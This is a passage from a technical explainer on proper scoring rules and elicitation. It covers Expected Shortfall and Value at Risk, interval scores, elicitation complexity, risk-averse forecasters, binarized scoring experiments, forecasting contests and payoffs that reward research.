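If the reported VaR is wrong, reporting the correct ES no longer gives the best expected score. With a reported VaR of 0, the expected score rises until the reported ES reaches 56, the expected cost of setting nothing aside. Reporting an ES of 60 has a better expected score than reporting the true value of 46. With quantiles, by contrast, moving one forecast towards the truth improves the expected score whatever the other forecasts are.

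ES forecasts could be compared on their own if everyone used the same, correct VaR. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* calls a property conditionally elicitable if it becomes elicitable once the questioner knows the values of some other elicitable properties. ES, the variance and the sum of two quantiles are all conditionally elicitable. Fissler and Ziegel leave open whether every conditionally elicitable property that also has an identification function once those values are known can be elicited jointly with some other properties.

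### Intervals

Forecasters often express uncertainty as a range, such as "between 19 and 91 umbrellas, with 80% probability". Many ranges contain 80% of the probability, so the questioner has to say which one they want. The usual choice is the equal-tailed interval, which leaves 10% on each side. Its ends are the 10% and 90% quantiles, and adding the two quantile payoffs gives a score for it. After rescaling, the forecaster loses the width of the interval, plus 10 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it:

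S = −(u − l) − 10 × max(l − y, 0) − 10 × max(y − u, 0),

where l and u are the lower and upper ends. For an interval meant to contain 90% of the probability, the factor would be 20. Statisticians call this the Winkler score. The shop's honest interval, from 19 to 91, earns −81 on average. Covering every possible outcome, from 10 to 100, earns −90, and a narrower interval from 25 to 85 earns −85. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* shows that the Winkler score is the only choice for equal-tailed intervals that meets some further desirable conditions.

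A questioner might prefer the shortest interval that contains 80% of the probability, which can differ a lot from the equal-tailed interval when the belief is lopsided. Suppose a mechanic thinks a repair will take an hour on average and that its duration follows an exponential distribution, so shorter times are always more likely than longer ones. The equal-tailed interval runs from about 6 minutes to 2 hours 18 minutes, which leaves out the most likely durations, those near zero. The shortest interval includes them, running from zero to about 1 hour 37 minutes.

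But *Scoring Interval Forecasts* proves that no score elicits the shortest interval in practically relevant settings. This answers a challenge from Askanazi and colleagues, who in 2018 listed what a score for such intervals should do. If two beliefs share a unique shortest 80% interval, every other interval of that length or less contains under 80% of the probability under each belief, and therefore under any mixture of them. The shortest interval thus has convex level sets, but, as with the mode, this is not enough to make it elicitable.

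A questioner who fixes the interval's length instead can pay a dollar whenever the outcome falls inside the interval, which is also the substitute payoff for the mode. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* finds that this is essentially the only score that elicits the most probable interval of a given length.

### Checking banks' risk models

Much of the interest in joint elicitation comes from finance, where banks and regulators use VaR and ES to measure risk. VaR has a serious flaw, which is that the VaR of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a bank has two unrelated loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a 95% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the two together have a VaR of 100. A bank that relied on VaR would conclude that assessing each loan separately removes the risk. The ES is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for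 the two together, well below the sum of 160.

Economists call a measure coherent if it never penalises diversification in this way and meets a few other conditions, such as doubling when every loss doubles. ES is coherent but not elicitable alone, and VaR is elicitable but not coherent. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* describes two solutions: using expectiles, which can be both coherent and elicitable, or keeping ES and asking for the VaR as well.

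Backtesting compares risk forecasts with later losses. It can answer two questions, the first being whether a bank's forecasts are consistent with its record. An identification function is enough to answer this, and the pair of VaR and ES has one with two parts. If losses vary continuously, they should exceed the reported VaR on about 5% of days, and the average of L(a, y) should be close to the average reported ES.

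The other question is which of two models forecasts better, for example a bank's own model or a standard one. This comparison requires a score. The regulator applies both models to the same days, scores each model's daily pair of forecasts, and compares the average scores.

Average scores can mislead if the record is short. Suppose the bank in the table faces the same risk every day. One model reports the true VaR and ES of 10 and 46, and the other reports 10 and 23. On the 98% of days when the bank loses 0 or 10, the second model scores higher by 0.48. On a day when the bank loses 100, the first model scores higher by 38.7. Over 250 trading days, the first model has the higher average score only if the bank loses 100 on at least four days. The expected number is five, but there is about a 26% chance of three or fewer, in which case the model that halves the ES looks better.

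### Starting from the score

The usual approach begins with a property and looks for a score that elicits it. Ince, Moresco and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing elicitable risk measures*, work in the other direction. They start with scores of the form

S(r, y) = −φ(|r − y|) × μ(r, y)

and define a risk measure as whatever report maximises the expected score. The function φ is convex and grows with the size of the error, while μ can penalise reports that are too low more heavily than reports that are too high. If μ is 0.95 when the loss exceeds the report and 0.05 when it falls short, φ(x) = x gives the 95% quantile and φ(x) = x² gives the 95% expectile. Higher powers give further measures.

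Any measure built this way is elicitable, so the designer can concentrate on its other features. Ince and colleagues work out which choices of φ and μ produce which features. For example, if μ depends only on the difference between the report and the loss, adding a guaranteed loss of $1 to a portfolio raises its measured risk by $1.

Their framework includes every coherent measure that is elicitable on its own, all of which are expectiles. It also includes every elicitable measure that meets the weaker condition of convexity, under which the risk of a blend of two portfolios is never more than the average of their separate risks, weighted in the same proportions. One of these is the entropic risk measure, (1/γ) ln E[e^(γY)] for a loss Y and a positive constant γ. It is not coherent, because doubling a portfolio can more than double its measured risk. It is elicitable by the revelation principle,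 because it is a one-to-one function of the mean of e^(γY).

For reports of several numbers, Ince and colleagues add scores of this kind and then translate the result. This method works for several quantiles at once or for the mean and variance, but not for VaR and ES, because no sum of separate scores can elicit that pair, even after a translation.

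## How many numbers a report must contain

Adding one number to the report is enough to elicit the variance or Expected Shortfall (ES), but other quantities need more. The elicitation complexity of a property is the fewest numbers a report must contain for the questioner to calculate the property from them, provided that some score makes the truthful list of numbers the unique best report. The list doesn't have to include the property itself. For example, the questioner can calculate the variance by subtracting the square of the mean of y from the mean of y².

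A property that is not elicitable can still have a complexity of 1. Suppose the outcome is −1, 0 or 1 and the questioner wants the square of the mean. The squared mean is 1 for a forecaster who is certain of −1 and for one who is certain of 1, but it is 0 for an even mixture of their beliefs. No score can therefore elicit the squared mean directly, but the questioner can ask for the mean and square the answer. So proving that a property isn't elicitable doesn't prove that it needs two numbers.

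The count also depends on which lists are allowed. Fissler and Ziegel require the property itself to be on the list, which gives the squared mean a complexity of 2. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham require each number on the list to be elicitable on its own. Under their rule, the favourite's chance of winning a 64-team tournament has a complexity of 63, the same as the full set of winning chances. Frongillo and Kash count only two answers, the name of the favourite and its chance of winning.

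### Hiding a distribution in one number

Some restriction is necessary because a single number can encode a whole distribution. Suppose a forecaster thinks a team has a 52% chance of winning, a 31% chance of drawing and a 17% chance of losing. The forecaster can alternate the digits of 0.52 and 0.31 and report 0.5321. The questioner can then separate the digits, work out the remaining 17% and pay the quadratic score for the three probabilities. Every belief has its own code, so the truthful code is the unique best report.

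Frongillo and Kash show that a single real number can encode even a distribution over all real numbers. The probabilities of falling below each fraction determine the distribution, and one number can encode that infinite list. Without a restriction, every property would therefore have a complexity of 1.

Such a code would have little practical use, because nearly equal codes can represent quite different forecasts. For example, 0.4499 means 49% for a win, 49% for a draw and 2% for a loss, while 0.4500 means 40%, 50% and 10%.

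Frongillo and Kash exclude these codes by counting only reports that have an identification function. For a list of k numbers, this function has k parts, and their expected values are all zero exactly when the list is correct. Each expected value is a weighted sum of the forecaster's probabilities, so the beliefs that share a report are those that satisfy k linear equations. The possible beliefs about a football match form a triangle, and the beliefs that satisfy one linear equation lie on a line across it. If the report is one number, every belief inside the triangle must share its report with the other beliefs on such a line. The digit code gives each belief a different report, so it has no identification function.

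Requiring an identification function is a mild restriction for most purposes, because the slopes of a smooth score usually provide one. But it excludes some reports that a questioner could pay for, such as the midpoint of the most probable interval of a given length. Dearborn and Frongillo prove that this midpoint, like the mode, has infinite complexity under this requirement.

### Bounds for a minimum expected cost

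The payoff for reporting an action together with its expected cost gives an upper bound on how many numbers are needed to find the lowest expected cost that any action can achieve. If the action consists of k numbers, k + 1 are enough. Frongillo and Kash also prove a lower bound by showing that any elicitable report that determines this lowest cost must also determine the best action.

The umbrella shop illustrates the proof. The shop expects demand to be anywhere from 10 to 100, stocks 91 umbrellas and has an expected cost of $4.05. A busier shop expects demand to be anywhere from 110 to 200, stocks 191 and has the same expected cost. Suppose both shops could give the same report. Someone who thinks the two beliefs are equally likely to be right would then give that report too, because a report that is best under two beliefs is also best under their mixture. The questioner would conclude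 that this person's lowest expected cost is $4.05. It is actually $8.60, from stocking 182 umbrellas, because no single stock level suits both ranges of demand. The two shops must therefore give different reports.

The argument works for any two beliefs with different best actions. Any action someone takes under a mixture of the two beliefs is worse than the best action for at least one of them. Eliciting the lowest expected loss therefore requires a report with at least as many numbers as eliciting the best action does.

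The questioner needs one more number if the best action does not determine its own expected cost. If the cost is (m − y)², the best action is the mean and the lowest expected cost is the variance. A one-number report that determined the variance would also have to determine the mean. But the beliefs that share such a report satisfy one linear equation, as do the beliefs that share a mean, so the two sets would have to coincide. People with the same mean but different variances would then give the same report, so the report could not determine the variance. If the cost is m² − 2my instead, the best action is still the mean, but the lowest expected cost is minus the squared mean, so one number is enough.

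These bounds give exact answers for many properties, as long as the range of possible beliefs is wide enough.

| Property | Numbers needed | A report that works |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean | 1 | The mean |
| Variance | 2 | The mean and the variance |
| ES at one level | 2 | The Value at Risk (VaR) and the ES |
| Weighted average of ES at k levels | k + 1 | The k VaRs and the weighted average |
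| Entropy with n possible outcomes | n − 1 | All but one of the probabilities |

The weighted averages of ES are spectral risk measures. Fissler and Ziegel's payoff for them uses a report of k + 1 numbers, and Frongillo and Kash showed that no shorter report works.

Entropy, the sum of −p(y) ln p(y) over all outcomes, measures how uncertain a belief is. It is the lowest expected loss when a forecaster reports a distribution and the loss is the negative logarithmic score. The best report is then the whole belief, so any report that determines the entropy must determine the whole belief too. This takes 63 numbers for the winner of a 64-team tournament, and no finite number is enough for a continuous quantity. The same is true of the sum of squared probabilities, which measures how concentrated a belief is. A questioner who wants a rough idea of the forecaster's confidence would do better to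 ask for the favourite and its chance of winning.

### Higher moments and the Gini coefficient

The nth central moment is the expected value of (y − m)ⁿ, where m is the mean. The second is the variance, and the third and fourth are used to describe how lopsided a distribution is and how heavy its tails are. A questioner can calculate the nth central moment from the means of y, y², ..., yⁿ, so n numbers are enough. But two equations identify the mean and the central moment c together, because the expected values of y − m and (y − m)ⁿ − c are both zero only when m and c are correct. The existing lower bounds therefore did not rule out a shorter report, and Frongillo and Waggoner listed the question as unresolved in 2024.

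*An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (Jia, 2026) proves that n numbers are necessary. The proof starts with two beliefs that share a report. All of their mixtures share it too, so the central moment must stay constant as the weight shifts from one belief to the other. The central moment is a polynomial in that weight, and its highest term disappears only if the two beliefs have the same mean. Any suitable report must therefore determine the mean. The harder part of the proof shows that covering a range of different means takes n dimensions.

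By the same method, skewness needs three numbers and kurtosis needs four. An examiner can therefore check a forecaster's mean and fourth central moment against a record of outcomes, but no payoff makes reporting those two numbers honestly the forecaster's single best choice.

Frongillo and Waggoner also listed the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. It is the average difference between two randomly chosen incomes, divided by twice the mean income. If half the people in a town earn $20,000 each and the other half earn $60,000 each, the coefficient is 0.25.

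The argument about mixtures also settles the case of the Gini coefficient. Let F(x) be the share of people who earn x or less. The average difference between two incomes is the integral of 2F(x)(1 − F(x)) over all x. When we mix two different distributions, this integral is greater than the weighted average of its values for the two, while the mean income equals the weighted average of the two means. So if two different distributions have the same Gini coefficient, every mixture of them has a higher one, and the two cannot share a report. The questioner therefore needs the whole distribution, as for entropy.

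Frongillo and Waggoner's open problems include the complexity of the mode when every possible density has a single peak, and Frongillo and Kash's include the complexity of the smallest confidence interval.

### Scoring against several outcomes

All of these bounds assume that the score uses a single outcome. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, study scores that use several independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between two such outcomes has an expected value equal to the variance. The questioner can therefore ask for the variance alone and pay

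−(r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)².

The earlier counterexample no longer applies. A forecaster who is certain of 0 expects two zeros, and one who is certain of 1 expects two ones. A forecaster who thinks each outcome is independently 0 or 1 with equal chances expects the outcomes to differ half the time. No mixture of the first two forecasts produces that expectation, because the outcomes match in both.

The forecaster must believe the outcomes are independent, though. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks each is equally likely. Two flips are then certain to match, so the best report is zero, even though the forecaster's belief about either flip has a variance of 0.25 (counting heads as 1 and tails as 0).

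Some reports can be much shorter if the questioner observes more than one outcome. The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, match. The questioner can elicit it with a single number r by paying −(r − 1[y₁ = y₂])², where 1[y₁ = y₂] is 1 if the outcomes match and 0 otherwise. Ecologists can use this quantity to measure biodiversity, and for a forest with 500 species, an expert would report one number instead of 499. The Gini coefficient also needs only one number if the questioner can observe two incomes. Reversing the sign of a score in *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) gives the payoff r|y₁ − y₂| − r²y₁.

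The questioner can also compromise between asking for more numbers and observing more outcomes. For the fourth central moment, four numbers are enough with one observed outcome, three with two, and one with four. But Casalaina-Martin and colleagues also construct a smooth property of beliefs about three possible outcomes that no single smoothly varying number can elicit, however many observed outcomes the score uses. Two numbers and one observed outcome are enough for that property.

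Training data seldom contain two outcomes for exactly the same input, so Casalaina-Martin and colleagues paired neighbouring data points. In their simulations, the outcome y followed a sine wave plus noise with constant variance. They used the pairs to fit a straight line directly to the variance, and compared it with an estimate from straight lines fitted to the mean of y and the mean of y². With enough data, the direct method was much more accurate. This test favours the direct method, because a straight line can match a constant variance but not a sine wave. Pairing also introduces error, because any difference between the means of neighbouring points inflates the estimated variance.

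### Asking for one property given another

A report can also be shorter when the correct value of another property is already known, a setting called conditional elicitation. If the questioner knows the mean m, scoring the report by its squared error against (y − m)⁴, where y is the outcome, elicits the fourth central moment with one number instead of four.

The questioner could get the mean from the same forecaster, but adding the two scores together may then distort the answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks that y is 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, and receives

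−(m − y)² − (v − (m − y)²)²

for reporting a mean m and a variance v. The true mean is 0.1, but the forecaster does best to report about 0.21. Moving m towards 0.5 makes (m − y)² easier to predict, which improves the score for v. Other payoffs avoid this problem for the mean and variance. For the mean and the fourth central moment, Jia's theorem implies that no payoff can.

Regulators face a similar difficulty with systemic risk, the danger that many financial institutions get into trouble together. *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (Fissler and Hoga, 2021) studies measures of a bank's losses when the market is in distress, meaning that the market's loss is at least as large as its VaR. CoVaR is a quantile of the bank's loss in those conditions, and marginal expected shortfall is the average loss. Neither is elicitable alone. Reporting either measure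 with the market's VaR gives the pair an identification function but, unlike reporting ES with VaR, does not make the pair elicitable.

Fissler and Hoga's solution is to keep two separate scores. The regulator compares forecasts by their scores for the market's VaR and uses the scores for the systemic measure only to break ties. A forecaster then has nothing to gain from misstating the VaR to improve the other score.

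Exact ties are rare in real data, so Fissler and Hoga use a statistical test of whether one model gives better systemic forecasts than another while its VaR forecasts are equally good. They applied it to losses on the German DAX 30 share index, with the American S&P 500 as the market. A model that allows for more simultaneous extremes outperformed a standard one, with p-values close to 3%. But only days of market distress provide evidence about the systemic measure, and at the 95% level a year of 250 trading days has about 12 of them. Fissler and Hoga conclude that one year, the evaluation period in international banking rules for VaR and ES, is too short for systemic risk.

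### Questionnaires and model outputs

A report on several properties can sometimes use the same number for more than one of them. Frongillo and Kash show that the complexity of a set of properties is at least the largest of their separate complexities and at most their sum. An investor who wants the mean, variance and Sharpe ratio of a return needs only two numbers, because the Sharpe ratio is the mean divided by the standard deviation. A report of five different quantiles needs five numbers.

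For a machine learning model trained on a loss that uses one outcome at a time, elicitation complexity sets the minimum number of outputs. A model that predicts the variance for each input needs two outputs, and a model that predicts the entropy of a label with 50 possible values needs 49. Adding internal parameters to the network doesn't reduce the number of outputs it needs.

A model is easier to train with a convex loss, but having enough outputs doesn't guarantee that one exists. Frongillo and Waggoner report that a convex loss always exists for a continuous property that is elicitable as a single number, but not always for properties that need several outputs. For minimum expected costs, Frongillo and Kash show that k + 1 outputs are still enough with a convex loss if the original cost function is bounded and curves upwards strongly enough.

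## Forecasters who dislike risk, want to win or must work for their answer

A strictly proper score gives honest reports the highest average payment, but most people also care how much the payment might vary. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely and the questioner pays 1 − (r − y)² dollars, which is the quadratic score plus a dollar. An honest report earns 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it doesn't. A report of 65% earns about 88 cents or 58 cents. The lower report reduces the average payment by only a quarter of a cent and narrows the gap between the two payments from 40 cents to 30.

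Economists describe such preferences with a utility function u, which gives the value that someone places on each amount of money. For a risk-averse person, u flattens as the amount grows, so losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps. If u(x) = √x, the forecaster chooses r to maximise

0.7 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3 × √(1 − r²),

and the best report is about 0.65. A forecaster who believes 0.3 would likewise report about 0.35. Greater risk aversion moves reports closer to 0.5, where the payment is 75 cents whatever the weather. A questioner who receives a report of 0.65 can't tell whether it comes from a risk-averse forecaster who believes 0.7 or a risk-neutral one who believes 0.65.

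If the questioner knows the forecaster's utility function, they can restore the incentive to be honest by paying the amount of money whose utility equals a proper score. For square-root utility, this is the square of the quadratic payoff above, so an honest report of 0.7 earns 83 cents if it rains and 26 cents if it doesn't.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, from November 2026, works out all the truthful payoffs for people with the utility function −e^(−θx), where a larger θ means more risk aversion. Such a forecaster wants the expected value of e^(−θS) to be as low as possible. The questioner can therefore turn the tangent construction upside down. Take a positive curve G that bends downwards, so that its tangents lie above it, and pay

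S(r, y) = −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + G'(r)(y − r)].

The expected value of the bracketed expression is the height at p of the tangent drawn at r. This height is lowest when r = p.

The value of θ depends on the unit of money. If the questioner multiplies every payment by a hundred, the forecaster behaves like someone a hundred times as risk-averse. Larger payments reduce the influence of outside interests, but they worsen these forecasters' distortion from risk aversion unless the questioner also changes the shape of the payoff.

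Questioners seldom know θ, so a payoff that is truthful for every value of θ would be useful. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* proves that the questioner can then only pay one fixed amount if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely occurs, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. The only exceptions are payments that ignore the report and some freedom over reports of exactly 0 or 1. Like the linear payoff, such a payoff reveals only whether the forecaster's probability is above or below one half.

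### Paying in chances instead of money

The usual way around this limit is to fix the prize and let the report affect the chance of winning it. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) proposed measuring the forecaster's error, drawing a random number and paying the prize if the error is smaller than that number. If the error is (r − y)² and the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of winning is 1 − (r − y)².

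An honest forecaster who believes 0.7 then has a 91% chance of the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it doesn't, or 79% overall. Any other report gives a lower overall chance. The forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, with no safer middle payment to aim for, so even someone who dislikes risk wants the highest overall chance. The questioner can elicit other properties by measuring the error differently.

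The version of *The Binarized Scoring Rule* published in 2013 reports experiments in which each participant used both the binarized rule and the quadratic score. Forecasts were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result when each participant used only one of the two methods.

A multiple price list also pays in chances, but it uses a series of simple choices. Healy's *Incentive Compatible Experiments* describes a list of 100 rows. In every row, Option A pays $8 if the event happens, and Option B pays $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely should choose A in the rows before row 70 and B in the rows after it, so the row where they switch reveals their belief. The questioner draws one row at random and carries out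 the choice made there. If this person switched at row 60 instead, they would get the worse option whenever the questioner drew a row from 61 to 69.

A forecaster facing the binarized score has to combine the chance of rain with the chance of winning in each kind of weather. With a price list, the forecaster only has to pick the better option in each row. Healy shows that the price list is truthful whenever every binarized score is, and that it needs weaker assumptions. But the penalties for misreporting are small under both methods. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 60% lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point under the binarized quadratic score and by half a point with the price list.

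Price lists also work for some other properties. To elicit the median of a test score, Healy suggests in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* that each row offer a choice between a 50% chance of $10 and $10 if the score is below x, with x rising from row to row. The respondent should switch to the second option when they think a score below x is more likely than not.

### When explaining the payoff makes reports worse

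Binarized scoring became popular with experimental economists, but reports still tended to cluster near the middle. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether the payoff itself caused this. They told participants the correct answer, so that any other report could be counted as false. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned the chance that the computer would select the red one (two in ten, for example), and then had to report that chance. They did this for ten rounds, with $8 prizes and the binarized quadratic score.

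About 60 students took part in each of several conditions. All learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but they received different amounts of detail about the payoff.

| What participants learned about the payoff | False reports, all rounds | False reports, stated chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
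| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of how the prize draw works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

In rounds where the stated chance wasn't 50%, 28.3% of reports fell between the stated chance and 50% when people had full details, compared with 5.8% when they had none. Another group began with no details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

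The numbers on the screen help to explain this. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it looks like giving up 5 points to gain 15. One participant wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance" of making money.

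Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, because Danz and colleagues found no link between false reports and a separate measure of participants' attitudes to risk. The improvement with the calculator suggests that some participants had trouble combining the chances, but many false reports remained. In a further test, 162 people chose from a list of paired chances without being asked for a belief. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance, and their choices again leaned towards the middle.

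These distortions can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women, with 142 students adding numbers for pay. Among participants given no details of the payoff for stating their beliefs, women put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. Among those given the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher using only the second group would have concluded that confidence did not contribute to the difference in entry.

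*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the middle, but only by reanalysing the original data. An unfinished study by Healy and John Kagel gives a different explanation for false reports. They put participants in teams of two and read the chat messages in which the partners agreed on an answer. Members of 5 of 34 teams under the binarized score discussed manipulating the payoff, as did members of 1 of 33 teams with a price list. Healy concludes that participants were more often confused or overwhelmed than strategic, but at that stage only he had classified the messages.

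The two studies also differ on harder questions. Healy and Kagel found that withholding details of the payoff worked well for easy questions but gave the worst results for hard ones, perhaps because the details helped people to concentrate. The details did not help in Danz and colleagues' harder task, in which participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their forecasts. About 33% of the reports from participants with full details were more than 15 percentage points from the correct answer, compared with 25% to 28% in most other conditions.

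Payment may not be necessary for good answers. In an online study, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared several methods with an unpaid question that asked people for their beliefs. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, an article on a research blog, the methods that are truthful in theory did not always produce better data than the unpaid question.

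Hiding the payoff is an uncomfortable solution, since the payoff is meant to motivate honesty. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers, so that a wrong answer lowers the payoff more. If a theory predicts that people will act when their probability exceeds 30%, the questioner can ask only whether it is above 30%. Another option is to ask for the most likely outcome and pay a fixed prize if the forecaster's answer is right. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) note in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that this gives forecasters a reason to answer truthfully, whatever their attitude to risk. Healy still recommends price lists for probabilities, but would explain the list in the opening instructions or an optional window and leave it off the screen where people answer.

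### Hedging when several answers earn money

A forecaster who receives several payments can use one to insure another. Suppose the forecaster with square-root utility who thinks rain is 70% likely also holds a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The forecaster will then have less money on a dry day than on a rainy one, so a lower forecast, which pays more on dry days, becomes more attractive. The best report under the quadratic payoff falls from 0.65 to 0.58.

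Binarized scoring doesn't prevent this. If the forecast's score sets the chance of winning a $1 prize, the best report is 0.49, because the forecaster values the prize more on a dry day, when they would otherwise have nothing, than on a rainy day, when they already have a dollar. The same problem arises in experiments that pay people both for playing a game and for forecasting their opponent's move.

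The remedy is to collect all the forecaster's answers and then pay for only one, chosen at random. If a coin flip decides whether the bet or the forecast counts, the forecaster never receives both payoffs, and the best report returns to 0.65 with the money payoff and 0.7 with the binarized one. Whichever answer is drawn, answering honestly gives the forecaster the option they prefer. Healy and two co-authors proved in 2018 that paying for one random answer is essentially the only truthful method if a researcher assumes only that people prefer a lottery that gives them their preferred option in every draw. In a 2011 survey that Healy cites, 56% of experiments paid for every decision and 25% paid for one at random.

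The method can distort choices in price lists, which pay for one random row. Brown and Healy (in a 2018 paper that Healy summarises) asked people to choose between a risky and a safer option in every row of a list. In row 14, 52% chose the risky option when any row might count, compared with 70% when they knew that only row 14 would count. When each row appeared on its own screen, the figures were 59% and 56%. Seeing the rows together apparently leads people to treat them as a single decision.

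In principle, people can hedge even when only one answer counts. If someone places one bet on red and another on blue from a jar with an unknown mix of the two colors, and one of the bets is chosen at random to count, they have a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. In another unfinished study, Healy and Sam Stelnicki found that only about 2% of participants' behavior fitted this strategy.

To elicit a whole distribution, Healy suggests dividing the possible values into ranges, asking for the probability of each, and paying for the answer about one range chosen at random. But with ten ranges, each answer has a one in ten chance of affecting the payment, so the questioner has to offer a prize ten times as large to give each answer the same incentive as if it were the only one.

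### Contests with one prize

Many organisations rank forecasters and reward the best, instead of paying each one their score. Forecasters then want to finish first, and a high average score is useful only if it helps them do that.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which the forecaster with the better quadratic score wins a prize. The first forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the second stays honest, the first can raise their estimated chance of winning to 80% by reporting 95%, because they then win whenever the event happens.

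Competition can also tempt forecasters to shift their reports slightly rather than exaggerate. Suppose three forecasters know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest forecast wins. If all three report the mean of 0.5, each has a one in three chance of winning. If one of them instead reports slightly less than 0.5, that forecaster wins whenever the quantity falls below that report, which happens almost half the time.

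Serious competitors think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, in which entrants forecast the results of a college basketball tournament. He modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, where the prizes were.

No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make the honest report strictly better than every other report for all possible beliefs. With one yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports held fixed, each report leads to one of four results for the forecaster: winning in both cases, in neither, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so some of them must lead to the same result when reported, and a forecaster who holds one of these would do just as well by reporting another.

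Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner by lottery. Let R be a proper score that always lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − y)². With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence the other scores, so the best strategy is to maximise their own expected score. As with binarized scoring, the result doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. It also holds if forecasters think their rivals know more than they do.

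In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% calculates a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 95%. Honesty is best, but the contest is now almost a coin toss, because the more accurate forecaster wins only 50.5% of the time if the true probability is 80%. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2% chance.

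Witkowski and colleagues prove that this drawback is partly unavoidable. They consider truthful contests between two forecasters on one event that apply the same rules to both, always give the more accurate one a better chance of winning, and have odds that don't jump when a report changes slightly. No such contest selects the more accurate forecaster more often than the lottery does.

With many events, the questioner can do better by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 100%, but getting close can take a very large number of events. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 80% and the other always says 90%. The better forecaster needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning the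 prize. If the questioner instead gave the prize to the forecaster with the best total quadratic score, and both still reported honestly, about 170 events would be enough.

The method also requires the events to be independent, and forecasters must believe that learning about one would tell them nothing about another. Questions about the same war or election probably don't meet these conditions. Frongillo and Waggoner report that a later contest needs fewer events but is only approximately truthful, and that further work has extended such guarantees to related events.

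An organiser may be able to tolerate some exaggeration. In one model that Witkowski and colleagues discuss, the simple average of forecasts from a winner-takes-all contest is more accurate than the simple average of honest forecasts. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts usually outperform a simple average, and that these methods can use honest reports.

### Paying for research

An honest forecast is of little use if the forecaster hasn't researched the question. A strictly proper score rewards research, but the reward may be too small to justify the effort.

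Suppose an analyst thinks a project has a 50% chance of success, and research would change that to either 75% or 25%. The questioner can spend at most $100 and pays 100 × [1 − (r − y)²], where r is the reported probability of success and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The analyst expects to receive $75 without research and $81.25 with it, so will do the research only if it costs less than $6.25. The questioner could instead pay $100 if the analyst correctly predicts whether the project will succeed, and nothing otherwise. Research then raises the expected payment from $50 to $75, so it is worth doing at any cost up to $25.

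In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the payoff that rewards research the most when every payment must stay within fixed limits. As in the barometer example, the reward is the average height of the curve G at the new beliefs minus its height at the old belief. The best curve is therefore a V with its point at the analyst's initial belief and sides as steep as the payment limits allow.

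Suppose the event's initial probability p is at most one half and the questioner's budget is B. The questioner can pay the analyst B if the analyst reports p or more and the event happens, and B × p/(1 − p) if the analyst reports less than p and the event doesn't happen. Without research, either report earns B × p on average. The questioner needs to know p to set these payments, but doesn't need to know what the research might reveal.

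The difference is larger for rare events. Suppose a forecaster initially puts the chance of an accident at a chemical plant at 1%, and an inspection has a 20% chance of raising that estimate to 5% and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero. With a $100 budget, inspecting raises the forecaster's average payment by only 4 cents under the quadratic score, but by 81 cents under the V-shaped payoff. That is about 20 times as much for the same maximum payment, though it may still be far less than an inspection costs.

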